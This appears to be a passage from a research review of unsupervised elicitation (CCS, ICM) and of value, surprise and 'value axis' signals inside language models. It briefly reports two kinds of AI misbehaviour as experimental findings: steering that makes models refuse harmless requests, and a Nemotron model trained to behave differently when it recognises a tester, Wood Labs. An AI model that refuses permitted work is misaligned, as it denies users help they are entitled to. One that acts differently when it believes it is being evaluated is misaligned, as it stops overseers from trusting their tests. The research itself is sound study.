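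The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to represent a given one, and training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They also tested two standard methods that do not use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which groups the data into clusters.

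In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and the task was to tell whether each was positive. Researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

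The probe in the theorem satisfies the consistency condition even though both versions of a question end in the same word. Its output is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations, so the two versions get opposite outputs. Subtracting the averages for "positive" and "negative" doesn't remove this pattern.

More realistic distractions had similar effects. When each prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it's positive", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, although PCA and k-means mostly predicted the right ones. Farquhar and colleagues caution that even in the first test,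 the probes may instead have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. PCA doesn't use the consistency condition, so the condition may contribute little to what CCS finds.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt one defence of searching by relations, which is that so few features will satisfy the relations that a person could check each one. Representing the beliefs of many different people can help a model predict text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. The same problem applies to value estimates, because a model that writes dialogue or negotiates may represent how well things are going for someone else, and that estimate could satisfy all the same relations as the model's estimate for itself.

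### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method replaces pairs of statements with a whole set of labels that have to make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a language model to label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It reads the model's predictions and not its activations, so it finds labels instead of a direction. It scores a set of labels D as

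U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures *mutual predictability*. For each example, ICM shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records the log-probability the model gives to this example's label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

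Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" have both been labelled true, and the next example is "5 + 5 = 10". Only one of the two answers to 5 + 5 can be true. Keeping 8 as the answer leaves labels that follow no rule the model would recognise, whereas if "5 + 5 = 10" is labelled true and "5 + 5 = 8" false, all three labels follow the rules of arithmetic and the model can predict each from the others.

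Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and changes a few at a time. At each step, it picks an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

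Wen and colleagues used the labels to train Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark:

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | Source of comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | Benchmark |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | Benchmark |
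| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | Crowd workers |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Benchmark |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored replies during reinforcement learning of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. In an earlier version of the work, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the one trained with them.

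Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the problem of prominent features. It excludes some of these features, because random labels can't be predicted from one another. But it favours any concept that the model can recognise from examples, and truth is only one of these. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the opinions of different personas. On questions about global opinions, a model given ICM's labels as examples predicted 71.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 71.2% when given the real labels. The method isn't tied to one set of beliefs, which is useful for representing different personas but a problem for finding the model's own beliefs.

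The method also fails when the model has no prior idea of the concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, ICM did no better than guessing. The same could happen with an agent's value estimate if the agent's goal is odd, like the lamp in the earlier example, and the prompt is only about whether things are going well.

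ICM also has practical limits. In some tasks, removing the penalty for contradictions led ICM to give every example the same label. Long examples are a problem because many have to fit into the model's input at once. ICM is also restricted to tasks with a few possible answers, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes to the computation needed to predict each label from all the others.

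### How well these methods hold up

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required the correct labels, and ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. Shrivastava and colleagues also think some of the TruthfulQA result may come from leakage, because the rule for contradictions used information about which answers shared a correct label.

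A much simpler method often did about as well. The model labels some examples, then labels more using the earlier labels as a guide, and repeats this once or twice. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that a high score on these datasets is "not a very high bar", and that tests should include misleading beliefs that are more prominent than the truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built such tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They ran CCS, PCA and the simple repeated method, which they used as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, and found three kinds of failure. Each has a counterpart in the search for a value estimate.

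The first problem is that methods without labels can pick up a prominent feature instead of the intended one. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the question in the prompt was whether they were factually correct.

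The second is unbalanced data. CCS and PCA did much worse at judging maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. When 1% or none of the computer commands in the training data were malicious, every method trained on those data had an AUROC of at most 0.75 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A capable agent produces similarly unbalanced data, because most of its runs succeed.

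The third is misplaced confidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In a summary of the work, they report that the repeated method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

For value, this failure is built into the CCS loss. Suppose a pair consists of the statements "this run will succeed" and "this run will fail", and the agent has just reached B, where the careful path succeeds 80% of the time. The correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a loss of 0.04. A probe that always outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of zero, although it is wrong about every run that ends in Pit. The loss can't reveal this mistake because it doesn't use the outcomes of the runs.

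## Value and surprise signals in individual units of language models

A language model's estimate of value, if it has one, could be spread across all of its activations or held in a few. Some researchers have looked for single units or features that behave like value estimates or like TD errors, which measure surprise. Their methods are again supervised, because they compare activations with known rewards.

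Some of the vocabulary for these signals comes from neuroscience. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how dopamine cells in the midbrain respond to rewards. They become more active when a reward is better than predicted, don't respond when it is fully predicted, and become less active when it is worse than predicted. As an animal learns that a pattern on a screen predicts juice, the response moves from the juice to the earliest cue that predicts it. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* notes that a TD error should behave in exactly this way. Biologists still debate how completely TD errors explain dopamine activity. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that stimulating one type of cell in the striatum of mice made dopamine cells respond much as a TD error would. The finding doesn't rule out a rival theory, in which dopamine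 signals that one event caused another.

### TD errors in a model that learns from its prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement-learning tasks as text. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using the record of earlier steps in its prompt.

In the first task, the model chose left or right to see an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to receive points. The first choice earned no points, so an agent that considered only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer the apple, even if apples led to more points. Each of the 100 experiments had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. The model often found the best pair of choices, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Q-learning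 predicted the larger model's choices better than a variant that considers only immediate rewards.

The team then had to find signals of value and TD error among the 8,192 activations that each of the model's 80 layers outputs for every token. This is hard because one activation often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept can be spread over many activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network meant to separate the concepts. It turns the activations into a list of features, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features for each input. The list in this task had room for 16,384 features, but at most a few dozen were in use.

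To interpret the features, Demircan and colleagues ran Q-learning on the same episodes and compared each feature with the algorithm's Q-values and TD errors. A feature in layer 34 matched the TD error best, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. Its activation jumped when the team changed the rewards or transitions partway through an experiment, as a TD error should. The correlation may be slightly inflated, because it is the highest among many features. The team also averaged the TD error over the last four steps, and chose four steps partly because that fitted the activations well.

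To test whether the model uses the feature, the team *ablated* it by setting it to zero and rebuilding the layer's activations from the remaining features. The model then earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Multiplying the feature by −10 weakened the match between later features and both Q-values and TD errors. As a control, the team ablated the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error, and this didn't make the choices less like Q-learning. This control is weak because the least correlated feature may rarely be active, in which case zeroing it would change almost nothing.

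In the other two tasks, the model predicted the next item in a sequence. In one, it read the moves and rewards of a separate Q-learning agent crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next move. Its predictions were better when the prompt contained the agent's true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards. In the other, it read a random walk among 15 words linked in three clusters and predicted the next word. This task had no rewards, so the team compared the model's features with the successor representation, which TD learning can build from the walk alone.

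| Task | Correlation with the TD error | Effect of zeroing the matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices for points | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Predicting an agent's moves | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Worse predictions |
| Predicting a random walk | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, where 25% is the best possible |

In the last task, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler signal that measures only how improbable each step was. Features matching the TD error reappeared soon after the ablated layer, so the model seems to have more than one way to compute them.

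A simpler explanation for the grid task results is that Llama predicts the agent will repeat its moves from the best episode so far. In the small grid, where the agent always started from the same place, this rule made much the same predictions as Llama. The team therefore tested both on a seven-by-seven grid with random starting points. The rule's accuracy fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves.

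This rules out simple memory but not every alternative to TD learning. Monte Carlo learning would also credit the choice of the apple with the points that followed, but it would update only at the end of the episode, without computing a TD error between the two choices. The team did not include it among the rival models. They repeated most of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B with similar results, although neither model was as good as Llama at making choices that earned points.

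In the grid task, the model only predicted the moves of another agent, which received the rewards. A feature that matches the TD error in this task therefore tracks how well that agent is doing. The study shows that a language model can compute something like a value estimate for a task described in its prompt, which is different from predicting a reward of its own.

### Predicting success from 1% of the activations

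Xu and colleagues looked for value in the activations themselves, without a sparse autoencoder, while models solved problems with checkable answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat writing an answer as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward is 1 at the end if the answer is correct. The discount is 0.99999, so the value is practically the probability of success.
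2. Train a two-layer probe on the activations of one layer by temporal-difference learning, with the reward as its target at the last step.
3. Apply the probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and measure how well it predicts whether the answer will be correct.
4. Add up the absolute sizes of the weights that connect each activation to the probe. Remove the activations with the smallest totals from the probe's input, leave the other weights unchanged, and measure the AUROC again.

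The AUROC stayed about the same even after Xu and colleagues removed 99% of the activations. They call the remaining ones *value neurons*. The name is loose, because each is a position in the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, whereas a neuron usually computes something from its inputs. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 positions, so 1% is about 36. The team found the same pattern in Llama, Gemma and Phi models, and in coding and instruction-following tasks as well as maths.

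The pruning test shows that a few activations are enough for the prediction, but not that the other 99% lack the same information. If the probe relied on question length, for example, many different small sets of activations might do equally well. The AUROC also wouldn't show whether pruning had made the probe's probabilities of success inaccurate.

The predictions are only modestly accurate. The table gives the AUROC for predictions made before the model starts to write, on competition maths (MATH500) and school science questions (ARC). The second column gives results for a linear probe on all the activations, following the method of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

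| Model and questions | Value neurons | All activations | Stated confidence | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, maths | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
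| Gemma-3-4B, science | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, science | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The number of words in the question predicts success almost as well as the value neurons do, and for the Qwen model it predicts better on both datasets. The differences within a row may be due to chance. Only a fifth of each dataset is held out for testing, which is 100 problems for MATH500, and an AUROC measured on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 0.1. The value neurons also had an advantage, because their scores come from whichever degree of pruning worked best.

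Before the model starts writing, its activations are the same for every attempt at a given question, so the probe's within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. The probe can only detect properties of the question, such as how hard it is for this model. At the end of the answer, when the activations depend on the attempt, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of maths problems.

### What the ablations damage

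The most striking result in the paper comes from ablating the value neurons. The team used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had been through reinforcement learning on maths. It normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500. They set 1% of the activations in a single layer to zero, choosing either the value neurons or a random set:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random units |
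|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Removing the value neurons left the model's recall of facts largely intact, so it did not disable the model entirely. But an accuracy of 1.2% is surprisingly low if the model lost only its estimate of success, because an actor in reinforcement learning can still choose actions without its critic.

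Answer length could also explain the difference between facts and maths. Suppose the ablation does general damage that adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at every token. A factual answer of five tokens would avoid such a mistake 97.5% of the time, but a solution of 300 tokens would avoid it only 22% of the time. The model would seem to have lost its ability to reason but kept its knowledge, regardless of what the ablated units encode.

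Xu and colleagues acknowledge two confounds that could produce such damage. One is that the value neurons may include some of the few activations that are often far larger than the rest in language models. Before a layer uses its inputs, the model divides them by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. Suppose that 99 of 100 activations have a size of 1 and the last has a size of 100. The root mean square is about 10, so the model shrinks the 99 ordinary activations to about 0.1. If someone sets the large activation to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the other 99 enter the layer ten times larger than usual. This would disturb everything the layer does, even if the large activation had nothing to do with success. A random 1% of the activations would usually miss the few large ones, so random ablations would look harmless.

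Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which affect how confident a model is in its next token mainly by rescaling the final activations. These neurons have little direct effect on which token the model ranks highest.

It is less clear why the probe would select a large activation that doesn't help it predict success. Each weight's error signal is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so large activations can dominate a probe's training. The training method used here rescales each weight's updates separately, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

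The team tested the explanation in layer 2 by ablating other components known for their unusual size or influence. These were massive activations (the very large values just described), super weights (single weights with an outsized effect on the model), rogue dimensions (positions that dominate measures of similarity between activations), and attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of the model's attention whatever they contain).

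| Ablated in layer 2 | MATH500 | School maths (GSM8K) | Science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Attention sinks | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

This is good evidence that large activations do not fully explain the effect in layer 2. The evidence is weaker for layers 3 to 5, where ablating the value neurons did even more damage. Xu and colleagues list large activations as an open problem. A more direct control would be to ablate random units whose activations are as large as those of the value neurons.

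A control of this kind can change the conclusion. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but finds features in two models at once. Some features specific to one model reappeared when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds, which suggests that these features were real. But in 100 paired tests, ablating them had no detectably larger effect on the task than ablating random features of matched size.

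The other confound is that the set of value neurons may depend on which sampled answers the probe was trained on. If many small sets of activations predict success about equally well, each training run will pick one of them partly by chance. The layer may also contain two or three activations that the model can't do without, for reasons unrelated to value. After ablation, accuracy would then collapse if the selected set included them and hardly change otherwise, so one large drop would be little evidence about value neurons in general. Repeating the selection and ablation with newly sampled answers would show how much the drop varies.

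The paper has some indirect evidence on this point. The team selected value neurons separately in the original Qwen model and in two versions trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the overlap between the top 1% in each pair of models, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number that appear in either set.

| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original and first trained version | 0.28 |
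| Original and second trained version | 0.29 |
| First and second trained versions | 0.24 |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 |

An overlap of 0.28 means that two models share about 16 of their 36 selected units, whereas chance would give fewer than one. The selection is clearly not arbitrary, but more than half of the set changes from one model to another. The shared units are also hard to interpret, because very large activations tend to appear in the same positions in all models derived from the same original. The two confounds could even combine, if the shared units account for the damage and the others account for the predictions.

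In the table, the two trained versions share no more value neurons with each other than with the original, so reinforcement learning probably did not create these neurons. Much of what they encode seems to predate this training, which rewarded the model for correct answers, so they are poor evidence that the model learned to anticipate that reward.

Nell Watson ran an independent, preregistered replication. Xu and colleagues thank her for it where they list the two confounds, but they don't give her results there.

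### Surprise from one paragraph to the next

Xu and colleagues also looked for *dopamine neurons*, their name for units that encode TD errors. They divided the model's solutions into paragraphs and sampled several continuations from the end of each one. They estimated the value at that point as the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and the TD error as the change in value from one paragraph to the next. If 80% of continuations succeed before a paragraph and 30% after it, the TD error is −0.5, and the paragraph probably contains a mistake.

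They then trained a small probe to predict these changes from the average activations over each paragraph, and pruned it in the same way as the value probe. The probe again predicted about as well after heavy pruning, but its predictions were weak even before pruning. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors averaged 0.28 over all layers.

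Noise in the estimates may be part of the reason. With ten continuations from each point, the difference between two estimates of an unchanged 80% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.18. The team therefore used only changes larger than 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.1, which includes many more changes due to noise, the correlation was 0.15.

In a few chosen examples, the activation of one unit in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. These examples can't show how reliably the unit does this. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the unit's peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% did not. The team takes this as a sign that the two kinds of unit are connected. The evidence is weak, since zeroing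 just 1% was enough to ruin the smaller model's maths, and zeroing 20% could change almost anything downstream.

The best evidence for the surprise signal comes from using it to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next step, the probe scored them, and the search continued from the one with the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy of three models on MATH500:

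| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dopamine probe chooses the step | 72.3% |
| Model estimates the probability that each step is correct | 67.3% |
| Choose the step whose least likely token is most probable | 66.2% |
| Choose a step at random | 66.1% |
| Most common of several complete answers | 65.0% |
| Choose the step with the highest average log-probability | 64.2% |
| Choose the step that reinforcement learning made more probable | 63.5% |
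| Always write the most probable token (greedy decoding) | 61.3% |

Almost half of the probe's 11-percentage-point gain over greedy decoding comes from sampling, since choosing a step at random already reaches 66.1%. The probe adds 6.2 points to that and beats the best of the other methods by 5 points. Its advantage varied by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached 54.6%, compared with 54.2% for taking the most common of several answers.

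The method in the second-to-last row relies on the result from the first section that the log-ratio of a model's probabilities after and before training reflects differences between action values. It did worse than random choice here, perhaps because the models are too far from the ideal policy that the result assumes.

The four candidates at each point are attempts at the same problem, so recognising which problems are hard can't help the probe choose between them. This makes the search stronger evidence than the predictions made before the model starts writing. A probe trained on MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, where it raised Llama's accuracy to 94.4%, from 90.7% with random choices.

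The gain doesn't show that the model itself uses this information. The probe was trained on graded continuations, which the methods based on the model's own confidence didn't have, and the team used the layer where the probe worked best. The search also seems to have used the whole probe rather than the pruned one, so the gain is stronger evidence that a layer's activations contain information about progress than that a few units hold it.

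## Directions that track whether things are going well

A direction in activation space can use all of a layer's activations, unlike the few units that Xu and colleagues called value neurons. In 2026, two teams looked for a single direction that tracks whether things are going well or badly on any task. Both took the difference between a model's average activations at good moments and at bad moments, rather than fitting a probe to graded answers.

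### A direction from a guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied whether a language model, while writing, tracks how likely its current approach is to work. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

They built their direction from a game in which the player has to rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. The only feedback is +1 or −1. After a success or five failed attempts, the player gets a new paragraph with the same criterion. The player works out the criterion somewhere between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on meets it on the first attempt.

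Qwen didn't play the game itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 such conversations in Qwen's style, which let the team decide when the discovery happened, and Qwen then read them. From each conversation the team took the first new paragraph after the discovery and split it at the point where it meets the criterion. If the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split falls at the dash. The *value axis* of a layer is

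axis = average over conversations of (mean activations after the split − mean activations before it)

The conversations used 50 different criteria, so anything specific to dashes or instruments should mostly cancel out. To score a text on the axis, the team averaged the cosine similarity between the axis and the activations at each token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

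On 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens after the split from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22, so it doesn't depend on the particular criteria used to build it. But the tokens after the split also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also separate them. The evidence that the axis is related to value comes from other tasks.

The construction also fits the definition of value less well than it seems to. By this stage of the game, the player knows the criterion and always meets it, so the chance of a +1 is close to 1 on both sides of the dash. The dash marks the point at which the player has done what the game requires. Qwen, as a reader, may be less sure of the outcome, but the two sides don't cleanly contrast low and high expected reward.

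Jiang and colleagues also fed the direction straight into Qwen's output layer to see which tokens it makes more probable. The two highest-scoring tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", but the researchers point to encouraging Chinese phrases that scored lower, such as those for "bonus points" and "figure out a way".

### Confidence, backtracking and code

Qwen attempted 455 problems from the AIME maths competition, and the team then asked it whether each answer was correct. They inserted each possible reply, and the reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. The reading averaged over the last ten tokens before the reply also separated problems where Qwen usually expressed confidence from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. This test compares the axis with Qwen's stated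 belief, not with whether the answers were right.

The team also generated ten solutions to each problem and looked for phrases that signal a change of course, such as "Wait" and "Actually". The 1,584 solutions with such a phrase had lower average readings than the other 2,966, even at the same length. Hard problems could cause both the low readings and the changes of course. The reading also dropped sharply just before a change of course, which is more informative because the problem stays the same throughout a solution.

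For code, the team compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with four altered versions of each. The correct solutions had a higher average reading than each type of altered version. Oddly, the gap was larger for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations) and single-letter variable names (0.69) than for logical bugs or syntax errors.

Consistently renaming variables makes a program harder to read but doesn't change what it does, so it should hardly affect an estimate of success. The weak response to bugs is easier to explain, since we wouldn't expect a model to lower its estimate because of a bug it overlooked. Together, these discrepancies suggest that the axis responds partly to how normal the code looks.

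### Steering towards high and low value

The team then steered Qwen along the axis in both directions, at layer 21 and at every token.

| Test | Towards high value | Towards low value |
|---|---|---|
| Is this partial solution likely to be correct? | More "yes" | Less "yes" |
| Is it likely to be incorrect? | Less "yes" | More "yes" |
| Solving maths problems | Less backtracking | More backtracking |
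| Writing programs | Fewer lines, comments and type hints | Longer programs with rambling comments |

Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of data a program expects. The reversed question is an important control because a vector that only made the word "yes" more probable would have raised that probability in both of the first two rows. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results either, since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. The results were similar at several later layers.

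In one of the paper's examples, Qwen had to write a program that decides whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Without steering, Qwen wrote a short program with type hints. Steering towards high value gave the same algorithm without the hints, and steering towards low value gave a different algorithm with a long explanatory comment. Steering made no difference to whether the program worked here, as all three are wrong and return "false" for turning "ba" into "ab", which takes a single sort.

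### How training moves the axis

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. Jiang and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word from a list. They then put each option from 160 new lists into the model's reply and compared the readings. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% after. The share rose in 44 of the 50 models. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest reading in 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% after.

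So training that never mentioned value shifted readings on the axis toward the preferred word, but only partly. After training, the models chose that word 88% of the time, yet it had the highest reading in just over a third of trials. Guessing the rewarded word from the readings on a single list would usually give the wrong answer, though averaging over many lists would help.

The change carried over to ordinary sentences, where the reading rose about 25 times as much for the preferred word as for control words. Models told to use their preferred word in function and variable names wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Control words had no such effect, and a word that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. This resembles the effect of steering, although here the only change was to the words in the program.

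Three further studies used prompts with no explicit goal. In the first, the team took about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and measured the model's position on the axis just before it began its reply. Questions such as "is Taiwan China?" had some of the lowest readings, but so did a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The highest readings came from requests to extract a fact from a passage and return it in a fixed format. Extraction requests made up 33% of the quarter of prompts with the highest readings and 0% of the lowest quarter. Politically sensitive prompts were rarest in the highest quarter.

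The base model, which has had only the first stage of training on large amounts of text, showed none of these patterns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that later training made Qwen more confident about precise requests and less confident about political ones. But they scored both models with the same axis, so the difference could also arise because the axis fits the base model less well.

In the second study, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on worked answers to school maths or science questions. Readings rose for correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not for a different maths benchmark. The third study used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to recognise a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a tester of AI systems, and to add type hints to its code when tested. The team built a new axis for this model. Readings were about 0.7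 standard deviations higher for prompts that mentioned access to Wood Labs than for prompts describing ordinary use, while the original Nemotron showed almost no difference. The trained model may associate tests with reward, or it may represent more clearly what counts as success in a test.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. Most of it concerns one small model, and they chose tests where they already had strong expectations about the result. There are many reasonable ways to build such an axis, and building it from one artificial game may have introduced features peculiar to that game. There is also no precise definition of a model's "belief about the current value" against which to check the axis.

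### A direction from a neutral maze

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started from training instead of text. They used reinforcement learning to teach several language models to navigate a maze made of emoji chosen to carry no emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index. One kind of tile gave a reward, another gave a punishment, and a third was neutral. The reward acted only through changes to the models' weights, so unlike Qwen in the guessing game, the models were never shown a score.

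The team averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. They defined the reward vector as the average for the rewarded tile minus the mean of the other two averages, and defined the punishment vector the same way. The two vectors were nearly opposite.

With only two kinds of tile, the two vectors would be opposite by construction, but with three, the cosine between them depends on where the neutral average lies. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5. A cosine near −1 means that the neutral average lies roughly between the other two, as it would on a scale from bad to good. The vectors also stayed nearly opposite when the team measured both from the neutral average alone, where equal spacing would give a cosine of +0.5.

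Outside the maze, the punishment vector behaved like a general signal that things are going badly. It made tokens about failure and impossibility more probable and aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues found the same pattern after swapping which emoji earned the reward, and with other model families, model sizes and training algorithms.

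They argue that this direction already existed and that training made use of it. Their best evidence is that vectors taken from a maze-trained model had the same effects on a copy that had not been trained on the maze. The effects also appeared in models that had been through only the first stage of training. In the copies without maze training, the direction didn't distinguish good tiles from bad, which makes sense because those models hadn't learned what the tiles meant. Maze training seems to have connected the tiles to a direction that later layers already responded to.

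The results largely persisted when the team replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given moves without receiving any reward, so the direction is unlikely to result specifically from reward. Something the two kinds of training share, such as making some moves more probable than others, may be enough to make the model use it.

Steering an untrained model also can't show that the model uses the direction without steering. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models along a good–bad direction while the models processed text, then let them make a choice. The steering shifted the choice even when the visible text was identical and only the stored activations differed, and stronger steering shifted it more. This dependence was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during DPO. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues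 (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that the direction itself hardly changed between those stages. A model may therefore represent good and bad before its choices depend on that representation.

### Comparing the two constructions

| | Value axis | Functional welfare axis |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed | None | Training in the maze |
| Signal of success | +1 or −1 in the text | Reward through weight updates |
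| Good moments | After a paragraph meets the criterion | Moves to the rewarded tile |
| Bad moments | Earlier in the same paragraph | Moves to the punished tile |
| Steering towards "bad" | Backtracking, low confidence, long explanations | Backtracking, uncertainty, refusals, negative self-reports |
| Base models | No pattern in Chatbot Arena prompts | Steering effects present |

Two different constructions produced directions with similar effects on confidence and backtracking. Together, these results are better evidence for a general signal than either alone, because position in a paragraph can't explain the maze results, and a peculiarity of maze training can't explain the guessing-game results. Jiang and colleagues describe the two axes as related, but measuring the cosine between them in a single model would test this more directly.

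The last row of the table may be consistent even though it seems contradictory. A direction can exist in a base model, and adding its vector can affect the model, before training has determined which prompts activate that direction.

### Confidence, tone or progress towards a goal

Positive tone is the easiest interpretation of the value axis to reject. The prompts with the highest readings are dry requests to fill in a data format, and *Swan Lake* is near the bottom, which is unlikely if the axis tracks cheerfulness. The preferred words are a cleaner test, because the same word can appear in the user's list or in the model's reply. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials where the preferred word had the highest reading rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list. If the axis tracked how pleasant a word is, we would expect a clear rise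 in both places.

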